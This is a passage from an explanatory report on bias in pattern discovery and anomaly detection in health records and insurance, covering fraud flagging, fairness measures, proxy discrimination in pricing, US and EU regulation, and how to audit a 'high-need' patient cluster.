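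Hospitals with unusually sick patients could also look suspicious. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on claims that began in the emergency room, where patients have less choice of hospital. The improvement over chance fell from 4.9-fold to 1.4-fold. The researchers consider a 1.4-fold improvement substantial, but if the baseline is still one in 12 hospitals, the top 50 would include about six named hospitals instead of the four expected by chance, a difference that could easily be luck. The drop may mean that part of the original result came from sicker patients choosing certain hospitals, although the emergency data also contain fewer claims.

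### Whose patients would bear the cost

The hospitals that the system flagged were almost all urban. They were also more often for-profit, treated more patients and kept them longer. A falsely flagged hospital has to spend staff time on an audit. Its patients, especially those with no other hospital nearby, could also be harmed if it responds by closing a service or avoiding complicated cases.

Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu compare flagged hospitals with others by rating, ownership, location, size and length of stay, but not by patients' race or income. They do not report whether hospitals with more poor or Black patients rank higher. Their data included demographic information, so someone with the same access could test this at least in part.

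Parts of the design should protect hospitals that treat poor patients. Medicare pays these hospitals a supplement, and the researchers subtracted such adjustments before comparing spending. In the 2022 version, they also excluded hospitals with fewer than five close peers from the peer analysis, because estimates based on so few comparisons would be noisy.

But the regression could be biased against the same hospitals. It estimates how ill patients were from their earlier claims, and people who put off care have few. When such a patient arrives seriously ill, the regression predicts too low a cost and attributes the excess to the hospital. A hospital with many such patients could therefore appear to overbill, though nobody has shown that this happens.

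Other recent work on claims also tries to give investigators more than a score. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) proposes explainable provider profiles for reviewers, and *CleverCatch* (2025) uses expert knowledge to guide detection. An explanation can help a reviewer dismiss a harmless flag quickly, for example by showing that a clinic stands out only for long visits with interpreters. Expert rules may also help with this, unless the experts already expect fraud from certain kinds of clinic.

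### What X-rays show about training data

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, measured how a group's share of the training data affects a detector's performance. They used chest X-rays from three large public US collections rather than records. They trained detectors only on X-rays without disease and varied the share of each sex, age group or race from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images constant. Each test set had equal numbers of healthy and diseased images and equal numbers from each group.

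Their performance measure is the probability that a random diseased image from the whole population scores higher than a random healthy image from the group. A low value means that the detector tends to give the group's healthy members high anomaly scores. An AUC calculated within each group would miss this problem because it depends only on the order of the group's scores, which stays the same if every score is too high by the same amount.

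Performance rose almost linearly with a group's share of the training data. The correlation was 0.98 in the experiments on sex and 0.97 in those on age, but only 0.68, with wide variation, in those on race. Training on only women instead of only men raised the score for women by about 0.09, and the reverse change raised the score for men by 0.05. Because the relationship was so regular, the researchers could train on the two extremes and predict the results for any mixture to within about 0.006 on average.

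Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal performance for both. In one collection, a detector trained this way scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Results were most equal when the training set was 70% women in one collection, 80% in another and 100% in the third. Differences between Black and White patients were not significant with balanced data. Gaps also grew when traits were combined. With a training set that reflected one Boston hospital's patients, the gap between men and women was 0.042 among the young and 0.085 among the old.

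The mechanism should also apply to health and insurance records, because an autoencoder still learns what is usual from its training data. The numbers and the linear relationship may not hold, however. Meissen and colleagues trained only on healthy patients, whereas a fraud detector usually learns from all claims, including fraudulent ones. Claims also depend on whether a patient sees a doctor, so groups with different access to care could differ more in claims than in X-rays. An insurer could run the same experiment by varying each group's share of the training claims and counting false flags, but it would first need to know which claims were honest.

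### Equal flag rates and the objection to them

An obvious remedy is to flag the same share of every group. An insurer could do this by ranking each group separately, but it would then have to use group membership in each decision, which is unlawful in some settings. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, avoid this by using group membership only in training. Their detector minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GF}}$$

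The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second penalises correlation between scores and group membership, which pushes flag rates towards equality. But the detector could also equalise the rates by flagging people at random, which the paper calls "laziness". The third term therefore penalises the detector for departing from the order in which an ordinary detector ranks people within each group. The constants α and γ set the balance between the terms.

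On six datasets, including credit records and tweets but no health data, FairOD made groups' flag rates nearly equal and detected outliers about as well as an ordinary detector. It relies on the ordinary detector to rank people correctly within each group, and that ranking may be wrong. Among the immigrant clinics, those that use interpreters most might get the highest scores. FairOD was also one of the four detectors in which Ding and colleagues found problems. *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (2021) points out that combining fair detectors can bring bias back, so making each detector fair would not be enough in a system that merges eight rankings.

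Critics of equal flag rates object that true fraud rates may differ between groups. Suppose fraud occurs in 190 of the 9,500 clinics in group A (2%) and 50 of the 500 in group B (10%). Flagging 5% of each group means 475 flags in A and 25 in B. Even with a perfect ranking, the flags would miss half of the fraudulent clinics in group B and include 285 honest clinics in group A. If the fraud consists of unnecessary operations, the missed cases would harm the immigrant patients whom the rule was meant to protect.

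A similar objection applies to prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to approve a treatment. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, argue against comparing approval rates because medical criteria legitimately differ between groups. They instead compared their company's error rates between groups on 7,166 cases that people had also reviewed, and most differences fell within a margin of five percentage points. That margin is wide for rare errors, since false flag rates of 1% in one group and 5% in another would fall within it.

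Comparing error rates is a better test of fairness than comparing flag rates when correct labels are available. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) describes equal accuracy and equal detection of true outliers as possible goals, but an unsupervised detector has no labels to check either against. Past investigations are a poor substitute for labels. Florida, Pennsylvania and New York account for more than a third of the Justice Department's hospital fraud cases, partly because its regional offices choose their own priorities. If an insurer investigates one group more often, it will find more fraud there, and a model trained on those findings will direct investigators back to the same group.

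Random audits would avoid this circularity. If 2% of clinics commit fraud, auditing 500 random clinics in each of two large groups would estimate each group's rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. The drawback is that about 980 of the 1,000 audited clinics would be honest.

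## How discovered patterns affect care and insurance, and which rules apply

Hospitals and insurers can use discovered patterns to decide whom to investigate for fraud, whom to phone, whom to invite into a trial, how to treat a patient and what to charge an applicant. In 2021 a US government health research agency asked the public how organizations use algorithms in health care. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 42 replies. The only insurer to reply wrote that algorithms were in "almost every aspect of our business", from care programmes to actuarial work and marketing.

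Most of the evidence of harm comes from algorithms that predict a known outcome. Harm from algorithms that discover groups in the data is usually plausible but not documented.

### Care programmes and outreach

Health systems and insurers use algorithms to identify patients likely to become seriously ill and offer them extra help, such as regular calls from a nurse. This benefits the patients selected, and the insurer too if fewer of them end up in hospital, but equally ill patients whom the algorithm passes over miss out. In the best-documented case, the cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied ranked sicker Black patients below healthier White ones. Even that study measured only whom the hospital selected, not how being left out affected patients' health.

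Few predictive tools have been closely examined for bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined four common models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals had used these models for more than a decade with little or no evaluation for bias.

*The Potential For Bias In Machine Learning And Opportunities For Health Insurers* (Gervasi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) traces where bias enters the data and models that insurers use. Some of the researchers came from an insurer, Independence Blue Cross. According to Fierce Healthcare's summary of their guide, *Health insurers may be using biased machine learning models*, insurers combine their own predictions with risk scores from vendors and "if-then" business rules. Such a rule could easily use a cluster label, for example by sending a nurse to any member in cluster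 4 who has had no eye test this year. Bias can therefore come from the records, the model, or the rule applied to the model's output.

Insurers are less likely to build models that predict who will develop a disease if it is rare or has no treatment they can easily offer to many people. Becker's Hospital Review's *Be wary of machine learning, study warns health insurers* (2022) gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects minority groups. Pattern discovery could help because nobody has to choose a disease in advance, but it can easily miss a small group of patients by placing them in a larger cluster.

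Models of avoidable hospital stays learn from past stays, so they tend to miss people who had trouble getting care. Models of whether patients take their drugs miss people who were never prescribed them, because an insurer that searches for missed refills will find only patients who had a prescription. Doctors are less likely to prescribe antidepressants, blood thinners and diabetes drugs to patients from racial and ethnic minorities, even when the evidence supports a prescription.

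Gervasi and colleagues suggest adding data on income, education, housing and transport so that the models depend less on past use of care. This could help an insurer find people who need a lift to the clinic. The same data would also make it easier to sort people by income through clustering, and the benefit would depend on what the insurer did with the groups.

One of several proposed audits compares each racial group's share of outreach with its share of the population, which is informative only if the groups are equally ill. The algorithm in the 2019 study would have passed this audit because Black patients were 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients whom the hospital selected automatically, even though sicker Black patients were losing places to healthier White ones.

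Another audit checks whether a person's prediction would change if they belonged to a different group but had the same health profile. If a model doesn't use race, changing only the race field will never change the prediction, even if the model uses proxies for race. The guide's remaining proposal is to compare error rates between groups, but this requires a known outcome, which discovered groups usually lack.

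### Trials, treatment and claims review

Trial sponsors can search records for patients who fit a discovered subtype and may be more likely to respond to a drug. This makes the trial smaller and cheaper, but it can disadvantage patients with sparse records. For example, the Penn asthma model put most patients who had neither an allergy code nor the relevant tests outside the type 2 class. A sponsor that recruited only from that class would rarely approach these patients, so the trial would provide little evidence of how well the drug works for them. This harm is plausible rather than observed, because Mayer and colleagues did not use their model for recruitment.

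A subtype can also guide treatment. One that reflects biology can help patients avoid drugs that would not work for them, but if it reflects access to care, a doctor may mistake a short list of recorded illnesses for low risk. Patterns from research data have had similar effects in routine care before. A standard equation for kidney function included an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of otherwise similar White patients. Jain and colleagues point out that this could restrict Black patients' access to transplants.

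Doctors' notes add another risk. Fierce Healthcare cites a University of Chicago study in which Black patients were two and a half times as likely as White patients to have negative descriptions, such as "non-compliant", in their records. A model that sorts patients by their notes could group patients with such descriptions together, and doctors might then offer that group less ambitious treatment, though this harm has not been documented.

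In claims review, insurers and premium payers benefit when a detector stops false bills, but honest clinics lose staff time to mistaken investigations, and their patients may lose services. Unequal harm to patients is plausible here too, but the Medicare fraud study did not compare flag rates by patients' race.

### When less care looks like less need

A decision based on a pattern can change the next year's records. A group that receives less care has fewer recorded visits, tests and diagnoses, so the next round of pattern discovery may treat the shortage of records as a sign of good health. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* notes that even an initially fair algorithm can become biased after deployment.

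A simple model shows when this makes a gap wider. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but group A gets ρ times as much care as group B. More care produces more records, so let the ratio of recorded illness be ρ to the power a. The hospital then divides the next year's care according to recorded illness, and the new ratio of care is the recorded ratio to the power b. After one round,

$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t^{\,ab}$$

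The exponent a is below 1 if extra visits mostly repeat diagnoses already on file. The exponent b is 1 if the hospital allocates care in proportion to recorded illness, and above 1 if it concentrates care on the group that looks sickest, as a programme for the top 3% of patients tends to do. If ab is 1, the ratio stays the same. If ab is 1.5, a ratio of 1.2 grows to 1.31, 1.51 and 1.85 over three rounds. If ab is 0.5, it shrinks to 1.10, 1.05 and 1.02.

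Feedback therefore doesn't always make inequality worse, but the risk is greater when a hospital limits its programme to the very highest scores. Feedback also acts more slowly in practice than in the model, because most care doesn't depend on an algorithm.

Other effects complicate the loop. Patients who join a care programme see more doctors and collect more diagnoses, so they can look sicker and qualify again. Untreated illness often gets worse until it leads to an emergency, which appears in the records too late to prevent the damage.

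Researchers have separately documented that poor access leaves gaps in records, that thin records can lower risk scores, and that low scores keep people out of programmes. To show that these effects form a loop, someone would have to follow a hospital through several rounds of pattern discovery. The hospital could also test for gaps in its records by offering a full check-up to a random sample of patients, whatever their cluster, and comparing the illnesses it finds with those on file.

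### What insurers can price

In US health insurance, insurers usually can't use a discovered pattern to set an individual's premium. Under the Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010, insurers that sell to individuals and small employers can vary premiums only by age, location, tobacco use and family size. An insurer can base the price of a large employer's plan on the workers' past claims, but it can't charge one worker more for being ill. Some products, such as short-term plans, are exempt from these limits.

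A ban on pricing by health gives insurers a reason to avoid sick people, since they can't charge them more, and pattern discovery could plausibly help them do it. *Machine learning in health financing* describes how patterns in spending and use of care could help an insurer exclude high-cost patients or certain conditions. For example, the insurer could find a cluster of expensive patients who take the same drug and then raise what members pay for it. Other customers might pay slightly less, while people who need the drug would pay more or choose another insurer.

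Life, disability and long-term care insurers can generally ask about an applicant's health and charge more or refuse cover because of the answers, so discovered patterns can affect prices more directly. Finer classification can lower premiums for healthy applicants, but people in a high-risk class may be unable to afford cover. *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics* reports that new rating factors have led to more and smaller risk pools (groups of customers who share each other's costs). It also notes that insurers typically don't use a risk score alone to set a premium or refuse an applicant.

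Outsiders have trouble checking what insurers do. Even in Colorado, where insurers must explain their use of outside data to the state, the law keeps the documents they submit confidential as trade secrets.

### Proxy discrimination

Proxy discrimination occurs when an insurer uses a variable that predicts claims partly because it reveals a protected characteristic. Suppose a disability insurer clusters applicants by their medical histories and finds a "regular" cluster, whose members see doctors at steady intervals, and an "irregular" one. The clusters are equal in size, and so are two ethnic groups, A and B. The expected yearly claims per person are:

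| Cluster | Group A | Group B | Share of cluster from group B | Cluster average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | $400 | $600 | 20% | $440 |
| Irregular | $500 | $700 | 80% | $660 |

An insurer that never looks at ethnicity would charge people in the irregular cluster $660 and those in the other cluster $440, before adding its own costs. Within each ethnic group, however, people in the irregular cluster cost only $100 more. The other $120 of the difference is there because the irregular cluster contains more people from group B. A member of group A with an irregular history would therefore pay $660, although similar members of group A cost $500.

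The insurer's price for cluster x is

$$p(x) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid x)\, c(x,g)$$

where g is the ethnic group and c(x, g) is the expected cost. Some actuaries propose replacing the cluster's own mix of groups with the mix among all applicants:

$$p^{*}(x) = \sum_{g} P(g)\, c(x,g)$$

This gives prices of $500 and $600, so the clusters differ by $100, as they do within each group. Total income still covers total claims in this example, but in other cases the insurer may have to rescale its prices. The average premium falls from $616 to $580 in group B and rises from $484 to $520 in group A. The insurer needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity to calculate these prices, so deleting that field would make the correction harder.

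### Whether pricing by risk is fair

Insurers argue that people should pay according to their expected claims, a principle called actuarial fairness. By that standard, members of group A, who cost $420 on average, would be paying for other people's risk at $520. A practical objection is that a competitor could attract the regular cluster by offering its old price of $440, leaving the first insurer with irregular customers who pay $600 and cost $660. If it raised its prices, more people might leave. A rule that binds every insurer prevents this undercutting, although some healthy people may still go without insurance.

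One reply is that insurers estimate risk from records, which may reflect access to care instead. If group B has fewer diagnoses because of poor care, the pattern misstates its risk, and pricing by it isn't actuarially fair either. This is a strong objection to patterns that misstate risk, but not to accurate ones.

Critics also object that even an accurately predicted high risk can result from poverty, dangerous work or earlier discrimination, so higher premiums add to a disadvantage that people did not choose. Insurers can respond that they didn't cause the disadvantage and that taxes or public benefits would correct it better. The dispute is partly about what insurance is for. Under US law, healthy people help pay for sick people in health insurance, while applicants for life insurance pay largely according to risk. Medical care is harder to go without, which is a good reason for the difference,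 but disability and long-term care insurance also protect people against losing their income or independence.

Both arguments appeared when Colorado debated its law on insurers' data in 2021. In its appeal *Take Action Now* (2021), the trade group NAIFA-Colorado objected that the bill would stifle innovation and restrict access to financial protection. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) supported the bill because it would require insurers to test their models, and cited credit scores, which tend to raise premiums for consumers of colour.

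### US federal rules

Section 1557 of the ACA bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department (HHS) issued a detailed rule under it (available on govinfo). Section 92.210 of the rule concerns "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool, automated or not, that a hospital, doctor or health insurer uses to support clinical decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination* mentions screening as one such use. The rule also restricts discriminatory benefit designs, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, so it could apply to the costly-drug strategy described above.

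Under § 92.210, organizations must not discriminate through their use of these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The eMERGE embeddings arranged patients by age and sex although the model received neither as an input, so this second duty might not apply to a hospital that based care on them. The ban on discrimination would still apply to how the hospital used them.

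Section 92.210 applies to the use of a discovered pattern, so a researcher can publish a biased cluster without violating it. Using that cluster to select patients for a care programme would bring it under the rule. HHS excluded billing and fraud detection tools from § 92.210, but the wider ban on discrimination still applies to health programmes when they use these tools.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in the HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026), which confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

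Two steps in 2025 made federal agencies less likely to act against a hospital whose clusters disadvantage one group by accident. When a cluster that never mentions race causes harm, it usually does so through a disparate effect, meaning a worse result for one group from a neutral rule. In April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that rest on disparate effects. In December, the Justice Department removed such provisions from its own regulations on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Neither step repealed Section 1557, and intentional discrimination remains illegal.

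Patients are also poorly placed to complain. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a policy proposal, points out that civil rights enforcement relies mainly on individual complaints, while harm from algorithms often appears only in statistics covering many people. A patient whom a care programme never contacted may not know it exists.

### State insurance regulators

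US states regulate most insurance practices. Their regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on artificial intelligence in December 2023. The bulletin reminds insurers to follow existing law, including bans on unfair discrimination, when AI makes or supports a decision (PropertyCasualty360, *NAIC Model Bulletin*, 2024). It is not binding on its own, and each state chooses whether to issue it. States that had done so by May 2026 include Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut and Delaware (NAIC, 2026).

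The bulletin covers many uses of AI, including marketing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection. But the NAIC deliberately left bias and harm undefined and focused on "adverse consumer outcomes", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. A discovered pattern therefore becomes a problem mainly through decisions that affect customers. The NAIC was more specific in its earlier principles, where it asked insurers to take active steps to avoid proxy discrimination, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* reports.

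Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes a trial, planned for March to September 2026, of a tool regulators would use to check insurers' AI systems. The results are meant to inform how states examine insurers, so the trial sets no fairness standard that a cluster would have to meet.

### Colorado's rules on insurers' algorithms

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169*, in force since September 2021, goes further by banning unfair discrimination in marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management, payment methods and claims. It defines an algorithm as a computational or machine learning process that "informs human decision making in insurance practices". Clustering fits this definition once an insurer uses the clusters to inform decisions, even if an employee makes the final choice.

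The law also defines when the use of outside consumer data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, is unfairly discriminatory. The data or model must correlate with a protected characteristic, and its use must lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

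Insurers can still make the actuarial argument under that last condition. If the disability insurer in the example had used credit data to form its clusters, it could argue that $660 matches the irregular cluster's losses exactly. A regulator could reply that a correlation is not reasonable if more than half of the price difference comes from the ethnic mix. The statute doesn't settle which reading is right.

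Life, disability and long-term care insurers can also use medical, family and occupational information that is directly related to illness or death, if they follow sound actuarial principles. They don't have to test this information separately unless they test an algorithm that combines it with outside data.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements. It has applied to health plans since October 2025 and also covers life and car insurance. Insurers that use outside consumer data must keep an inventory of their data and models, monitor them, and have a system for detecting and correcting unfair discrimination by race. The regulation's testing framework covers only race, although the statute also protects other groups. If a model that uses outside consumer data informs a decision to deny or change a health treatment, a clinician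 acting for the insurer must be responsible for the decision.

For health plans, outside consumer data does not include medical records, so an insurer whose models use only medical records is exempt from these requirements. It must still follow the statute's general ban, but otherwise it only has to file a yearly statement, signed by an officer, that it doesn't use outside consumer data. If it added purchasing habits to its clusters, the full requirements would apply. The exemption leaves a large gap, because medical records alone can reveal race and reflect unequal access to care.

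ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that in June 2026 Colorado again excused insurers from describing quantitative tests in their annual reports, because the state had not adopted testing standards. Insurers' other duties still apply. The law doesn't require insurers to collect customers' race, so many would have to estimate it before running such tests.

A broader state law, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology whose output, including a classification or ranking, materially influences important decisions about a person. A cluster label could count as such an output. But the law treats insurers subject to the 2021 statute as already compliant in their insurance business. It also exempts most hospitals and health plans from its main duties, though they must still give patients a general notice and make disclosures about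 financial assistance decisions. The law's definition of an important decision excludes fraud prevention.

The 2026 law replaced an earlier one that never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the duties to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The new law relies on notices, corrections of false data and human review. These help people who know they received a bad decision, but don't require anyone to compare results between groups. People can still sue under existing state discrimination law. A lawsuit by xAI, an AI company, could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

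### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so clustering used only for scientific research or only to detect insurance fraud is exempt. If a company develops clustering to set health insurance premiums, the high-risk duties will apply before it quotes a price to any customer.

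Developers of such systems will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and insurers will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the systems. Unlike the US rules, the EU rules therefore also cover the data from which a pattern comes. The EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

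## How to measure unfairness in patterns that have no correct answer

Most fairness tests count an algorithm's mistakes and compare the counts between groups. A hospital that finds a "high-need" cluster in its records can't do this directly, because nobody has a list of the patients who truly belong in it. The hospital can still look for unfairness by comparing the cluster with something else, but two reasonable choices of comparison can give opposite answers.

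### Which measures need labels

Suppose a cluster is supposed to contain the patients who have a certain condition. Four comparisons between groups are common:

| Name | What the auditor compares between groups | Requires knowing who has the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all patients who are in the cluster | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share of patients with the condition who are in the cluster (sensitivity) | Yes |
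| Predictive equality | Share of patients without the condition who are in the cluster (false positive rate) | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of the cluster's members who have the condition (precision) | Yes |

The labels can be missing because no one has collected them or because the class has no agreed definition. A doctor can usually tell from a chart whether a patient has depression, so a hospital can get those labels by paying for the doctor's time. For a class without an agreed definition, like type 2 asthma in the Penn study, an auditor has to use a substitute, such as how many patients in each group later have severe attacks.

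Developers of commercial tools also lack a correct answer to check their patterns against. *Pattern Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that clusters insurance claims to find systematic underpayments and denials. Its developers judge the groups by how coherent they are and how much money is at stake, using data from two client organizations, and do not claim to recover a "true" clustering. Judging groups by money makes sense for a billing department, but it gives little weight to patients whose care is cheap.

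The developers also plan to insert known errors into the data and check whether the system finds them. An auditor could test fairness in a similar way, by inserting the same pattern into the records of two groups and comparing how often the algorithm detects it. The auditor would then have correct labels, though only for the inserted pattern.

### Five families of approach

*What is Fair?* (2024) reviews group, individual and causal measures of fairness for health applications. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* found 63 measures in 42 publications, and most of the measures compare a model's performance with known outcomes.

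In *Rethinking fairness in unsupervised healthcare AI*, Adouani, Annane and Chelly Dagdia (2026) reviewed the work on fairness in methods without labels and sorted it into five families. They call the field "conceptually unsettled", and the families are indeed based on different ideas of fairness.

Representation parity means that each group makes up a fair proportion of every cluster, usually matching its share of the population. If 20% of patients belong to group B, so should about 20% of each cluster's members. *FiSH*, a paper on finding geographical hot spots fairly, describes this as the most common form of group fairness. It is popular partly because it needs no labels. Its weakness is that groups can differ in illness, so a fair cluster may not match the population. A cluster of prostate disease, for example, should not be half female. Many of the 70 clusters that Xian and colleagues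 found depend on age and sex for good medical reasons.

Individual fairness means treating similar patients similarly. *A Notion of Individual Fairness for Clustering* (2020) requires every person to be at least as close, on average, to the members of their own cluster as to those of any other. It tests how often standard algorithms break this rule, using data that include liver patients in India. A patient meets the rule if their silhouette score is zero or more. In the earlier example of a clinic with four patients, every patient passes when the clusters are divided by access (0.46) and fails when they are divided by illness (−0.13). The result depends on who counts as similar, and when most of the columns measure visits and prescriptions, patients with the same access to care count as similar.

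Measures in the performance dependence family compare how well a method works for each group. For example, an analyst could calculate the average silhouette score separately for Black and White patients. *FUSION-AD*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, compares the performance of its risk predictions by sex, age, ethnicity and education, and reports gaps of at most 0.03 in AUC and 0.05 in sensitivity. For the patient subgroups it discovered, it reports an overall silhouette score of 0.42 and a purity of 0.79, where purity is the share of patients who belong to the most common known class in their cluster. These overall figures don't show whether the subgroups fit some patients worse than others.

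Statistical inference can estimate how much of a gap could be due to chance or to a legitimate difference, such as age. An analyst could shuffle the group labels among patients of the same age with the same number of chronic conditions, and recount how many members of each group are in the cluster. If the real gap is larger than the gap in nearly all of 10,000 shuffles, then chance, age and the number of conditions don't explain it. But a statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter, and the test can miss a serious gap if the group is small.

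Under welfare-anchored approaches, a cluster is unfair if using it leaves one group worse off, even when every group has the right share of members. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2025) presents a version for prediction models, in which the auditor subtracts the harm of wrong decisions from the benefit of correct ones for each group. Roy, Sharma and Salekin (2026), in *Ethical Fairness without Demographics in Human-Centered AI*, warn that aiming only for parity can backfire. Welfare is closest to what matters to patients, but to measure it an auditor has to know how the hospital will use the cluster and how bad each kind of mistake is.

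### Auditing a "high-need" cluster

A practical audit can draw on several of these families. The auditor compares each group's share of the cluster, compares need and outcomes across groups, refits the clusters without utilization inputs, tests their stability in each group, and examines the decision that will depend on the cluster.

Suppose a hospital plans to offer regular calls from a nurse to everyone in its "high-need" cluster. The hospital has 800 patients in group A and 200 in group B, and the auditor counts a patient as having high need if their record lists three or more chronic conditions.

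| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 800 | 200 |
| In the cluster | 240 (30%) | 36 (18%) |
| Patients with three or more conditions | 200 | 80 |
| Of these, in the cluster | 160 (80%) | 32 (40%) |
| Patients with fewer conditions | 600 | 120 |
| Of these, in the cluster | 80 (13%) | 4 (3%) |

The ratio of the selection rates is 18% divided by 30%, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies use to enforce employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Group B is therefore under-represented in the cluster, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that the cluster is unfair, because group B might be healthier.

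In this case group B is sicker, since 40% of its members have three or more conditions, compared with 25% in group A. The cluster includes 80% of the people with that level of need in group A, but 40% of those in group B. This gap of 40 percentage points is much stronger evidence of unfairness than the ratio, because it compares people with similar needs. Of the 80 high-need patients in group B, 48 would get no calls.

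The auditor should also compare the cluster's members from the two groups. Of the members from group B, 89% have three or more conditions, compared with 67% of those from group A. A likely explanation is that people in group B have to be sicker to get in, as Black patients did in the study of cost prediction, so the higher figure doesn't show that the cluster works better for them. Emergency admissions over the following year would be a further check, as long as the auditor measures them before the calls begin.

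The number of recorded conditions is an imperfect measure of need. If 20 group B patients outside the cluster have three or more conditions but incomplete records that show fewer, the cluster includes only 32 of the group's 100 high-need patients. Using laboratory results or a patient survey would make the comparison less dependent on past care.

### Refitting the clusters and testing stability

To find out where the gap comes from, the auditor can remove the utilization columns and cluster the patients again. Suppose the new high-need cluster includes 76% of high-need patients in group A and 64% in group B. The gap has then fallen from 40 points to 12, so most of it probably came from the utilization columns. The auditor should also refit the clusters several times with the original columns, because the gap may vary from run to run.

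Some researchers already leave out more than visit counts. *Predictive performance of the SOFA 2.0 score for in-hospital mortality*, a study of heat stroke, clustered 292 patients without using treatments, severity scores or outcomes, to avoid the circular reasoning of defining a subtype by severity and then finding that it predicts severity. The study used 28 physiological and laboratory measurements from the first 24 hours in hospital. Even these measurements depend partly on care, because someone has to order the tests.

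When one category is likely to dominate the clusters, as insurance did for the spine patients, an analyst can leave it out of the distance calculation and then use it to break down the results. *Pattern Intelligence* did this with insurers and contracts.

Stability should also be tested separately for each group. The auditor draws random samples of the patients, clusters each sample, and counts how many of the original members return to the high-need cluster. If 216 of the 240 members from group A typically return, but only 18 of the 36 from group B, the overall rate is 85%, even though half of the group B members would get or lose their nurse calls depending on the sample. The auditor should count only members of the cluster, because including the 164 people in group B outside it could make the group look stable if they stay outside.

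### Checking the decision

Being in the cluster can help or harm a patient, depending on how the cluster is used. If a nurse calls the patients in it, the main concern is the 48 high-need patients in group B who are left out. If an insurer used the same cluster to choose whose bills to investigate, the main concern would be people who were put in it without good reason.

An auditor can express this as net benefit. Suppose that calling a patient who doesn't need it does a quarter as much harm as calling a high-need patient does good, perhaps because it uses up the nurse's time. The net benefit per person is

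$$\text{NB} = \frac{\text{high-need patients called} - 0.25 \times \text{other patients called}}{\text{all patients in the group}}$$

The net benefit is (160 − 20)/800 = 0.175 for group A and (32 − 1)/200 = 0.155 for group B. These values are close only because a larger share of group B is high-need. If the hospital called every high-need patient and nobody else, the net benefit would be 0.25 in group A and 0.40 in group B. The cluster therefore achieves 70% of the possible benefit in group A and 39% in group B.

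The auditor often has to rely on the planned use, because clusters seldom reach the clinic. Lisik, De Kok and colleagues reviewed the clinical usefulness of clusters found by machine learning in *Good things come in threes* and concluded that the clusters lack practical use, largely because of weak methods. If a hospital later uses the cluster for something else, someone has to repeat this part of the audit.

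### What a small labelled sample adds

When experts can label patients, a hospital can have them review a few hundred charts. Most patients will stay unlabelled, because reviewing a single discharge summary can take up to ten minutes and often involves several clinicians. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) presents a method called Infairness that uses data from both labelled and unlabelled patients.

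The researchers start with a model that gives each patient a score and a yes-or-no classification. Within each group, they use the labelled patients to estimate how the chance of truly having the disease depends on the score, the classification and other information, such as age and insurance. They then apply this estimate to every unlabelled patient, which gives each one a probability m of having the disease. If D is 1 for patients whom the model classifies as having the disease and 0 for the others, the estimated sensitivity in a group is

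$$\widehat{\text{sensitivity}} = \frac{\sum_i D_i\, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

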